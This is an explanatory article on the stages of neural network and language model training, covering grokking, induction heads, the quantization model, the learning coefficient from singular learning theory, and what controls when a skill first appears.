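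This preference for simple solutions early in training, known as simplicity bias, depends on the optimiser as well as the data. Ordinary gradient descent moves fastest in the directions where the gradient is largest. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, rescales each update so that all directions within a table of weights get steps of about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that under a simplified version of Muon, all patterns in the linear network grow at the same speed, and a pattern of strength $s$ is complete after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. With strengths of 4 and 1, the weak pattern is complete in half the time the strong one takes. Gradient descent, given the same network and data, learns the strong pattern well before the weak one.

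The optimiser can also affect which solution the network learns. Dragutinović and colleagues built a task with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all connected by one shared layer, and trained on 14 of the 49 combinations. Gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly. The network trained with gradient descent also gave correct answers for the other 35, while the one trained with simplified Muon had memorised each combination separately.

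Learning simple things first isn't always an advantage. In another experiment, every handwritten digit in the training images came with an extra pixel whose position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better than Muon at recognising digits without it. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to be the easier clue. These are small experiments, and they don't show how much large language models would differ under the two optimisers.

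### Grokking and hidden progress

Power and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on modular division, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, and held back some of the problems for testing. The network answered the training problems almost perfectly early on, but its accuracy on the test problems stayed low for far longer before rising sharply to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump grokking. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* reproduces the result.

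A network's accuracy can jump suddenly even when the underlying learning is gradual, because accuracy records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Barak and colleagues (2022) studied parity problems, in which a network has to say whether an odd number of certain hidden bits are 1. A network that uses only some of these bits does no better than chance. According to Windows on Theory, the error dropped abruptly, although the weights on the relevant bits had been growing much more gradually. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had grokked modular arithmetic and traced the jump in accuracy to a mechanism that had gradually strengthened in its weights. They used the term "progress measures" for quantities that reveal this kind of hidden progress.

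Steady growth can be hard to see, as the linear network shows. After $1\tau$, the network has learned only 0.7% of the weaker pattern, but that is already 7 times the starting amount. After $2\tau$, it has learned 5%, about 52 times the starting amount. A graph of the network's answers would be nearly flat throughout, while a graph of the logarithm of $a$ would be close to a straight line from the first step. But it is hard to know what to plot. Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only because they had worked out how the finished network did the arithmetic.

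It is harder to say whether grokking happens in language models. The original experiments trained a network repeatedly on a small set of problems, whereas language models usually train on most of their text about once.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once its loss was low and stable. They found no moment when the whole model grokked. But when they sorted the data into groups, the loss on a group often levelled off well before scores on related test questions began to rise, and the delay was longer for harder material.

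OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Li and colleagues found that similar texts took increasingly similar routes through the experts even after the model's loss on those texts had stopped falling. The differences between routes had correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 with test accuracy. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were calculated from at most ten checkpoints, and almost any two quantities that change steadily over so few points will correlate strongly. "Memorised" also has a looser meaning here than in the original experiments. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have a low loss on text it has not yet read, which is a form of generalisation.

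Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections to that study. It fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delays may not come from pretraining alone, and it defined grokking without a set of held-out examples. Their own experiment tested small models of 35 to 130 million parameters on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. They then searched the training text for the key phrase in each pair, such as "this sketch", and compared pairs whose phrase appeared there with pairs whose phrase did not.

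For five types of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on seen phrases 100 to 900 steps before they did on unseen ones. Dividing the same sentence pairs at random did not produce such delays. The models' preference for the correct sentence, measured on a continuous scale, mostly rose over the same period, so the change was not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. The overall loss fell smoothly and did not show when the models learned each type of grammar.

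These delays are modest compared with classical grokking. The five types came from a set of 67, after the researchers removed those that the models learned too early, too late or not at all, and others that did not suit the method. A sixth type qualified but showed no delay. Phrases that never appear in the training text are also likely to contain rarer words, so part of the delay may reflect poor knowledge of those words rather than of the grammar. The random divisions would not detect this. The study shows only that small models handle familiar phrases before they apply the same rule more widely, not that they suddenly discover the rule.

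### How many jumps make a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed the quantization model to explain how the loss curve can be smooth if skills arrive in separate steps. In this model, a network's knowledge is a long list of separate skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some skills are useful for a large share of tokens and others for very few, with frequencies that follow a power law. The network would learn the most frequently used skills first.

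A simple version uses frequencies that are easy to add up. Let the $k$-th most common skill matter for a fraction $p_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$ of all tokens, so that the first few fractions are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. Suppose that a token adds 1 to the reducible loss if the network lacks the skill for it and 0 otherwise. After the network has learned $n$ skills, the average reducible loss is

$$L(n)=\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

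| Skills learned | Reducible loss | Share of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The model learns each skill all at once, but after the first few dozen the individual steps are too small to see, and the total loss follows a power law. The exponent depends on the skills' frequencies. If the frequency $p_k$ of the $k$-th most common skill falls roughly as $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss after learning $n$ skills falls as $n^{-\alpha}$.

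A simple version of the quantization model, a hypothesis about language models, assumes that every skill takes up the same number of parameters and needs the same number of examples. It predicts that if the exponent for model size is $\alpha$, the exponent for data is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is always smaller. With the original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, the size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the fitted 0.28. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the implied data exponent is 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. So the simple version does not match the better fit, although a version in which skills differ in difficulty might.

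The evidence is better for artificial tasks. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) combines the quantization idea with the S-shaped curves of the linear network and tests the resulting formula on a set of parity problems, some much more common than others. Calibrated on the first skill alone, the formula closely matched how a two-layer nonlinear network acquired the later ones. But the designer of such a task chooses the skills and how often each appears, and there is no agreed list of the skills in ordinary text.

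In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly broke a task into parts. A small transformer had to predict 16 output bits, each of which depended on 3 of the 16 input bits. Its total loss had long plateaus and sharp drops. When they plotted the loss for each output bit separately, the drops coincided with the network learning the rule for a single bit. The network spent most of its time on the plateaus finding the right inputs. When the researchers steered its attention towards those inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

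The network learned the 16 rules in different orders with different seeds. The rules were all equally common and complex, so nothing in the data favored learning one before another. In the numerical example above, the most common skill is three times as common as the second, but the 1,000th is only 0.2% more common than the 1,001st. If the frequencies of real skills are similar, networks should learn the common skills in the same order in every run, while the order of the rare ones should depend largely on chance.

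## Stages observed while language models are pretrained

The best-documented stage in pretraining is the point when a model develops a mechanism for exploiting repetition in text. In nearly all text, a name, phrase or line of code that has appeared once in a passage is likely to appear there again, so this skill helps with a large share of tokens. If networks learn their most widely useful skills first, every language model should acquire this one early and at about the same point.

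### Induction heads

Suppose a passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" and a few sentences later the model reads "Mrs" again. An induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises its probability. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the next position, so the start of "Dursley" carries a record that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head searches these records for the current token and copies the token at the matching position. This works for any tokens, even in random sequences, so it doesn't depend on memorised word pairs.

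Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, which for large models came 1–2% of the way through training. The loss curve also had a small bump during this period, although most new skills are far too narrow to show up in the average loss.

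In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the change made models better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. It also made them worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues chose the window as the period when in-context learning improved fastest, so the improvement inside it is expected. They found that the induction heads and the bump appear in that same window. To test whether the heads cause the improvement, they changed the architecture. An induction head takes two layers, so a one-layer transformer cannot form one, and the one-layer models never showed the jump. This may also be why Kaplan and colleagues found a lump in their trend between one-layer and two-layer models. When Olsson and colleagues let each head blend in information from the preceding token, one-layer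 models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models with only attention layers eliminated almost all their in-context learning.

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments at full scale and only about 15 checkpoints per model. They also acknowledge that the two changes could have a common cause, such as the network learning to pass information between layers.

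Experiments on artificial tasks support the causal account. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer had to pick the correct one of two labels in its input. It first learned to choose between them at random, then jumped to 99.99% accuracy as its induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a similar network to 19 quantities that could change during training. Only the three that make up an induction head became large. Training those three alone produced nearly the same learning curve, slightly faster.

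Induction heads also meet Brainerd's requirement for a cause that researchers can measure separately from the behaviour. Researchers can identify the heads by their attention patterns on random tokens, then measure in-context learning on ordinary text. But the heads do not form at a fixed point in training, since a small change to the architecture shifted the timing.

### Why a learner might switch suddenly

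Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a general reason why learning might come in stages. It describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every possible setting of the parameters a weight according to how well that setting explains the data. The total weight of a region of similar settings depends on its free energy, which for large amounts of data is approximately

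$$F = nL + c\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $L$ is the average loss of the best solution in the region, and $c$ is the learning coefficient, which measures how complex that solution is. The logarithm is natural. The region with the lowest free energy gets almost all the weight.

Compare a simple solution with $L=0.10$ and $c=5$ to a complex one with $L=0.09$ and $c=25$:

| Samples | $F$, simple solution | $F$, complex solution |
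|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,130 |
| 19,800 | 2,029 | 2,029 |
| 30,000 | 3,052 | 2,958 |

The simple solution is favored at first because the complex one has a larger complexity penalty. The extra penalty grows only with the logarithm of $n$, while the benefit of the complex solution's lower loss grows in proportion to $n$. The two are equal when $0.01n=20\log n$, at about $n=19{,}800$.

The switch is sharp because a region's weight is proportional to $e^{-F}$. The simple solution has over 1,000 times the weight of the complex one at 19,000 samples, but with only 8% more data, at 20,600 samples, the complex solution has about 1,500 times the weight of the simple one. If the complex solution had a loss of 0.08 instead, the switch would come at about 9,100 samples. The data and the architecture determine all these quantities, so in this theory, as in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues,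 abrupt stages arise without a schedule built into the learner.

Watanabe's theorem concerns Bayesian learning, so it applies to gradient descent only by analogy. Gradient descent holds one set of parameters at a time and may never reach a better region if no downhill path leads there. Also, $n$ is not the number of training steps. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use the theory as motivation and say that its general connection to deep learning is not yet understood. They cite an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which very small networks jumped between solutions under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and estimates of $c$ changed suddenly at the jumps.

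### Measuring how complex a checkpoint is

The learning coefficient depends on how many ways the parameters can change without raising the loss. Near a solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{c}$, where $c$ is the learning coefficient. If the loss from a parameter $w$ is $w^2$, the settings within $\epsilon$ span a width of $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the parameter contributes 1/2 to $c$. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, the parameter contributes 1/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The simple solution in the example above could therefore have 10 ordinary parameters that matter, and the complex solution 50.

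Nobody can calculate $c$ exactly for a working language model, so researchers estimate it around each checkpoint. The result is the local learning coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation Timaeus, estimated it as follows:

1. Load a checkpoint and record its loss.
2. Start 20 separate random walks from its parameters.
3. At each step of a walk, move the parameters slightly downhill, pull them back towards the checkpoint and add random noise.
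4. Record the loss at each of the 200 steps in every walk.
5. Average these losses, subtract the checkpoint's own loss, and multiply the difference by a constant, which was 21.7 for their language model.

If the disturbances raise the loss by 0.5 on average, the estimate is about 10.9. The walk can move in flat directions without raising the loss, which keeps the estimate low. In theory, steepness alone doesn't affect the estimate. A given movement raises the loss more in a steeper valley, but the stronger downhill pull keeps the movements smaller, and the two effects cancel.

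The estimate diverges if the steps are too large. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the walk can move to a place with lower loss, which makes the estimated complexity negative. In theory, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is usually not at one in the middle of training. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable anyway, but they describe the reason as an open problem.

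Unlike the progress measures in the grokking experiments, this method lets researchers detect a change without first knowing how a network solves its task. They still have to work out what the change is.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues applied this method to a transformer with about 3 million parameters. It had two attention layers but lacked the layers that process each token separately in a normal language model. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of English text.

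They drew a boundary wherever the estimated coefficient levelled off. First they smoothed the curve lightly, then calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. A boundary is a point where this slope reaches zero, or where it comes closest to zero and falls below a set tolerance. The method gave five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | Main change found |
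|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Frequencies of token pairs (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common strings of three or more tokens (common n-grams) |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None identified |

Separate measurements support these descriptions. The model's predictions were closest to the true frequencies of token pairs around step 900. Deleting the model's information about token positions had almost no effect on its loss before then, but increased it afterwards. That fits with learning longer strings, for which token order matters. In-context learning improved in LM4, as expected from the work of Olsson and colleagues.

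Some of this order is unsurprising. How often a token follows each pair of tokens determines how often it follows a single token, so a model can hardly master longer strings without knowing about pairs. An induction head of this kind also needs a previous-token head to supply information about which token came before. Brainerd would object to both sequences because the earlier item is part of the later one.

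The step from predicting common strings to forming induction heads is more informative. An induction head works on random tokens, so its definition doesn't require the model to have learned common strings first. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the two may be linked, because predicting common strings may also involve previous-token heads. If so, the model would build a component for the earlier skill and reuse it for the later one, much as learning the first term of a staircase function makes the next term easier to learn.

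The stages are also less distinct than they appear in the table. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to pass information to each other in LM2, before their attention patterns changed measurably, and the previous-token heads kept strengthening through LM4. LM4 lasted 8,500 steps, or 17% of the run, so it was not sudden.

The fall in the coefficient during LM3 is puzzling. Gradient descent adds one pattern after another in the linear network, and the switch in the free-energy example also goes from simple to complex, so neither example suggests that a model would get simpler during a stage. Hoogland and colleagues found an even larger fall in a second experiment, in which a transformer with about 50,000 parameters learned to predict numbers from examples in its input. The model first guessed zero every time, then learned to use the examples, and later got worse at handling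 unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. The coefficient fell by a total of 56.4 over the third and fourth of the model's five stages. Many weights near the output had shrunk to zero by then, which may explain part of the fall.

### The same order in other models

The early sequence, from short strings to longer ones, also appears in many models besides this small one. Michaelov and colleagues found their succession of phases, up to strings of five words, across 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Mamba and RWKV models passed through the same phases, even though they have no attention heads and so cannot contain induction heads of the kind described above. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of the 18 models trained for the study correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between different architectures.

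Networks with different architectures went through the same outward phases, which is strong evidence that the phases follow a fixed order but only weak evidence that the networks develop the same way internally. The shared order may come from the training text, where short strings recur more often than long ones.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for internal structure shared by the 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues used and three others trained with different seeds. For each token in its context, they estimated how perturbing each of the 16 attention heads would affect the prediction of that token. They then reduced the 16 numbers for each token to a position on a two-dimensional map. At step 900, different kinds of tokens were still mixed on the map. They later separated, and the tokens that induction heads help to predict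 moved away from the rest during stages LM3 and LM4.

The map also showed a new structure, a cluster of spaces and line breaks that Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin" and link to heads that count such tokens. They note that this structure is important partly because the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into tokens, left many spaces as separate tokens.

The maps looked very similar in all four models, but UMAP, the method used to draw them, can distort distances and densities. Wang and colleagues reply that they relied only on large features, which depend on which points are close together, and checked them against the original numbers. At the end of training, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation. It mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole favour or suppress a token, so much of the structure visible in the maps comes from the remaining 5%. Since all four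 models have the same architecture and training text, their similarity shows only that the structure persists when the random seed changes.

### Grammar before meaning

Larger public models let researchers look for stages in more familiar parts of language. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They tested word forms by comparing the probabilities of endings such as "I love books." and "I love book." In the Pythia models, the preference for correct forms started to grow by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. This growth started at about the same point in the smallest and largest models. OLMo 3 seemed to follow a similar course, but its developers haven't released checkpoints early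 enough to show the start.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also measured how closely the model's internal representation of a word resembled its final form. In Pythia, this similarity started to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. They conclude that models learn word forms before meanings.

That conclusion compares two different kinds of measurement. One measures whether the model prefers a correct answer, and the other measures how close a representation is to its final state. A representation could capture a word's meaning well and still keep changing. The second measure must also reach its maximum at the last checkpoint, however long training continues. Pythia's representations settled after about 100 billion of its 300 billion training tokens, and OLMo 3's settled after about 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion, which is roughly a third of the way through in both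 cases. If learning the meanings of words took a certain amount of text, OLMo 3 should not have needed 20 times as much as Pythia. The length of the run, or the learning-rate schedule that goes with it, seems a better explanation for when the representations settle.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared the checkpoints' internal activity more directly in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They used crosscoders, networks trained to describe the activity of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. A feature might respond to plural nouns, for example. They then estimated how much turning off each feature would weaken the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects.

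In Pythia-1B, accuracy on verb agreement rose from chance, about 50%, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. At 1 billion tokens, important features included detectors for fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists". By 286 billion, they included detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. Bayazit and colleagues see a gradual move from particular tokens to more abstract categories. Accuracy levelled off long before the internal changes stopped, as it did in OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B.

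One example from Bayazit and colleagues fits poorly with Piaget's requirement that later stages incorporate earlier ones. A detector for the noun "woman" faded in importance and then partly recovered, with 55% of its combined effect at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. This is one feature from a short selection, and the study did not set out to test stages in Piaget's sense. But it suggests that a feature important at one checkpoint need not become a permanent foundation for later ones.

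### Breakthroughs under a smooth curve

A model's loss may fall smoothly even on one kind of token. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes POLCA, a method for finding changes that such a smooth curve hides. It splits each change in loss into contributions from different directions of movement in the parameters, then groups tokens whose loss changes in similar ways along one direction. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The overall loss on each group fell smoothly, but the contributions from certain directions changed suddenly.

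Some parameter changes helped the model with one group of phrases but hurt it on another, usually by a smaller amount. The first group contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "my brother, a doctor". The second contained phrases with a similar form but a different function, such as items in a list. An average over both groups would hide part of the change.

These results show that sharp changes can occur while the loss falls smoothly, but not that the model acquired a skill suddenly. If the total loss on a group of tokens falls smoothly, the model's predictions for that group are improving gradually on average, even if the change along one direction is sharp. Searching many directions and groups is also likely to produce some jagged curves by chance. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also report a transition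 that is not visible in the loss. Their finding is based on the words that a 3.6-million-parameter model produced, and a single small model is limited evidence.

### Whether the boundaries are found or chosen

Whether a change looks sudden depends on the scale of the graph. Pythia-1B learned verb agreement in the first 1–2% of its training, which looks like a jump on a linear time axis. The same change looks gradual on a logarithmic axis, because going from 128 million to 4 billion tokens takes about five doublings of the data. Bayazit and colleagues picked their turning points by inspecting graphs of accuracy and internal similarity. This is a sensible way to choose checkpoints for study, but another researcher might have chosen different ones.

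Hoogland and colleagues have a stricter rule, and they list the choices that affect it: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance. In reply to the charge of arbitrariness, they say that once these choices are made, the rule finds the stages with no further human judgement. They also repeated the training with five seeds. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run, and LM5 split further in three.

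Some of the four boundaries are more secure than others. The coefficient peaks at about step 6,500 and reaches a trough at about step 8,500, and these points stay the same whether time is measured on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. At steps 900 and 17,000, the coefficient's rise only slows, so whether these count as boundaries depends on the tolerance. Even the trough is shallow, at 1.57 below the peak, and heavier smoothing might remove it. *Embryology of a Language Model* puts the end of LM3 at step 9,000 instead of 8,500 for the same model, so the exact positions should not carry much weight.

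A different measure would also have produced different stages. Hoogland and colleagues tried curvature, a more common way to describe the landscape around a solution, and found only one of the four boundaries in their number-predicting model. They argue that curvature mainly reflects the steepest directions and misses the flat ones that the learning coefficient detects. Two of the four boundaries were also clearly visible in that model's loss, so at least those two don't depend on using the learning coefficient.

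Hoogland and colleagues divided the run using the coefficient alone, then searched each interval for changes in behaviour and structure. Because they didn't fit the division to the behaviour, the agreement between the two is more convincing. But a network changes all the time, and researchers with enough measurements could find something notable in almost any interval. Hoogland and colleagues found nothing in LM5, which covers two thirds of the run, so the search doesn't always succeed, although they mostly used measurements that earlier work had linked to induction heads and simpler strategies. A harder test would be to fix the rule for dividing the run and the expected changes in advance, then apply both to a new architecture. Hoogland and colleagues present their two models as case studies and expect that other architectures, data or training settings may lead to different development.

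## What sets the moment a skill appears: data, settings and chance

Even if stages come in a fixed order, their timing can vary. For example, a forecaster can't predict when induction heads will form, or whether they will form at all, just from knowing that they come after a model learns common strings. To find out what controls this, several research groups have changed one factor at a time, such as the data or the random seed, and checked when a skill appears.

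### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained transformers of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size and the context size, which is the number of tokens in each training sequence. To find when induction heads appeared, they gave each checkpoint a random string of tokens twice in a row and scored it by the strongest attention from the second string to the tokens an induction head would copy. The score stayed low, climbed steeply and then levelled off during training. They fitted three straight lines to this curve and took the first bend as the moment induction heads appeared.

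With six Pythia models added, they had 35 models, and fitted this equation:

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here $U$ is the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form, $B$ the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the context size. Each step uses $B\times C$ tokens, so the number of tokens read by then is $e^{13.26}B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$. For three of the settings that they repeated with extra seeds, the equation gives:

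| Batch size | Context size | Predicted steps | Observed steps (average of three seeds) | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 410 million |

Induction heads do not appear after a fixed number of training steps or tokens. When the batch size doubles, they appear after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens. Model size had no detectable effect on when they appeared, across models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

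The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the equation's accuracy because both numbers include the product $B\times C$. In a stricter test, the equation was fitted to 28 of the models and used to predict the number of steps for the other seven. Over five rounds, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation. The seed mattered little. In the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues ran with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the arrival step was between about 2% and 16%.

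The equation has no term for the learning rate, which Aoyama and colleagues kept the same in all the models they trained themselves. It may also fail for longer contexts. A longer context gives the model more repeated phrases to learn from but makes the right earlier token harder to find, and they suspect the second effect eventually outweighs the first.

Two settings that a developer chooses in advance predict the timing of this one skill fairly well. This clearly supports the data-and-compute view, though researchers had to discover induction heads before anyone could write an equation for their timing.

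### What the data must contain

The data determine whether induction heads form, and batch size and context size determine when. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real English and controlled two properties of it, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. Reliability is how often such a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

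They trained 60 models on different combinations and found a fairly sharp boundary, roughly at

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

Induction heads need a reliability of about 0.20 to form if half of all tokens are repeats, and about 0.37 if only a tenth are. The fit behind these figures has a mean squared error of 0.019, or a typical error of about 0.14 on an attention score from 0 to 1. The number of repeated pairs alone doesn't determine whether induction heads form. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1, but induction heads formed only in the first case. Copying seems to have to work often enough for a model to learn it, and it usually fails when many repeats are unreliable.

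Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of natural-text passages that contained a repeated pair, while keeping the batch and context sizes constant. More repetition made the induction heads strengthen faster but had no statistically significant effect on when they began to form. However, the correlation between repetition and the starting point was −0.64, and with so few settings a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

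*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment with pictures. The pictures came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A transformer saw eight characters with their labels, then had to label a ninth. During training each character always had the same label, so the model could either memorise the labels or look for the same character among the eight examples. To see which it had learned, the researchers tested it on new characters with randomly assigned labels, which it could label only by using the examples. They also tested it on familiar characters that were missing from the examples, which it could label only from memory.

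They found several properties of the data that pushed the model towards using the examples:

- Burstiness, meaning that a character which appears in a sequence tends to appear there several times.
- A large number of different characters, each of them rare.
- Labels that change from one sequence to another but stay the same within each.
- More variation between drawings of the same character.

Burstiness wasn't enough without a large number of characters. Variation makes the task harder, so its effect surprised Chan and colleagues, but it hampered memorising even more than it hampered using the examples.

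Ordinary language has similar properties. A rare surname, for example, may be absent from a thousand articles and then occur ten times in one. Language also has a few very common words and many rare ones. When the characters followed that kind of distribution, one model could both memorise the common characters and use examples to handle new ones. With an even distribution, models that were better at one of these were worse at the other.

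Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, which read a sequence one item at a time and have no attention, were trained on the same data but did not learn to use the examples. In some transformers, the ability appeared early and then declined as the model came to rely on memory. This fits poorly with Piaget's requirement that later stages incorporate earlier ones, since the later strategy displaced the earlier one.

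### Blocking a structure while it forms

Changing the data affects many skills at once. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) instead interfered with one internal structure in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One might link verbs to their objects, for example, and another might link adjectives to their nouns.

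In normal training, these heads appeared abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The order was the same with three different seeds. But the order alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement, and among finished models with different seeds, those with more of this structure were not better at grammar.

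So Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum\gamma$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises such attention and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. With the penalty applied throughout training, the structure did not form and the later improvement in grammar did not occur. This is much better evidence that the improvement depends on the structure than the fixed order of the two alone. It isn't quite conclusive, because the penalty may also have disrupted other functions of attention between related words.

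Rewarding the grammatical structure throughout training gave the model an early advantage but left it worse in the end. Penalising the structure caused an early drop in the loss at around step 6,000, perhaps because the model had found a different strategy that the grammatical one normally crowds out. Chen and colleagues therefore tried applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps. These models did better than normal ones at first, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If the penalty continued beyond the early drop, the model did worse and had lasting trouble forming the structure. Lifting the penalty during the drop gave the worst results.

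These runs used the same text and the same number of steps, so total data and compute would not distinguish them. They differed in when a small penalty term in the loss was switched on. Defenders of the data-and-compute view can correctly reply that the loss function is part of the optimisation method, but predicting the penalty's effect still required knowing what the model was in the middle of learning.

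### An example can help early and hurt later

The same is true of individual training examples, according to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025). Data attribution tries to identify which examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. The classical method assigns each example one fixed influence, calculated at the end of training. Lee and colleagues calculated each example's influence at many checkpoints during training.

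Researchers made small random changes to a checkpoint's parameters, much as they would to estimate the local learning coefficient, and recorded the losses on pairs of examples. Giving more weight to one example should help the model with the other if their losses tend to rise and fall together, and hurt if one loss tends to rise when the other falls.

They first tried this on the two-table linear network of Saxe and colleagues. While that network is learning to tell animals from plants, extra training on the dog helps it with the sparrow, because most of what it still has to learn about either animal is true of both. Later, when the network is learning to tell mammals from birds, extra training on the dog makes it worse on the sparrow by pushing its representation of the sparrow towards mammals. The harm is greatest when the network begins to separate mammals from birds.

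Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect such peaks. Suppose that a learner is switching between two solutions, and has put a share $\pi$ of its weight on the first. The switch adds this much to the covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$:

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example $i$. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 halfway through the switch but only 0.09 when one solution has 90% of the weight. The effect is also largest for examples on which the solutions differ most, so a peak can reveal both that a transition is happening and what it is about. As with Watanabe's theorem, the derivation is for a Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues describe the link to gradient descent as the main gap in their theory.

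For the linear network, they could check the predictions by retraining with an example removed during one short period at a time. Removing the example affected the loss most when its estimated influence was at its peak.

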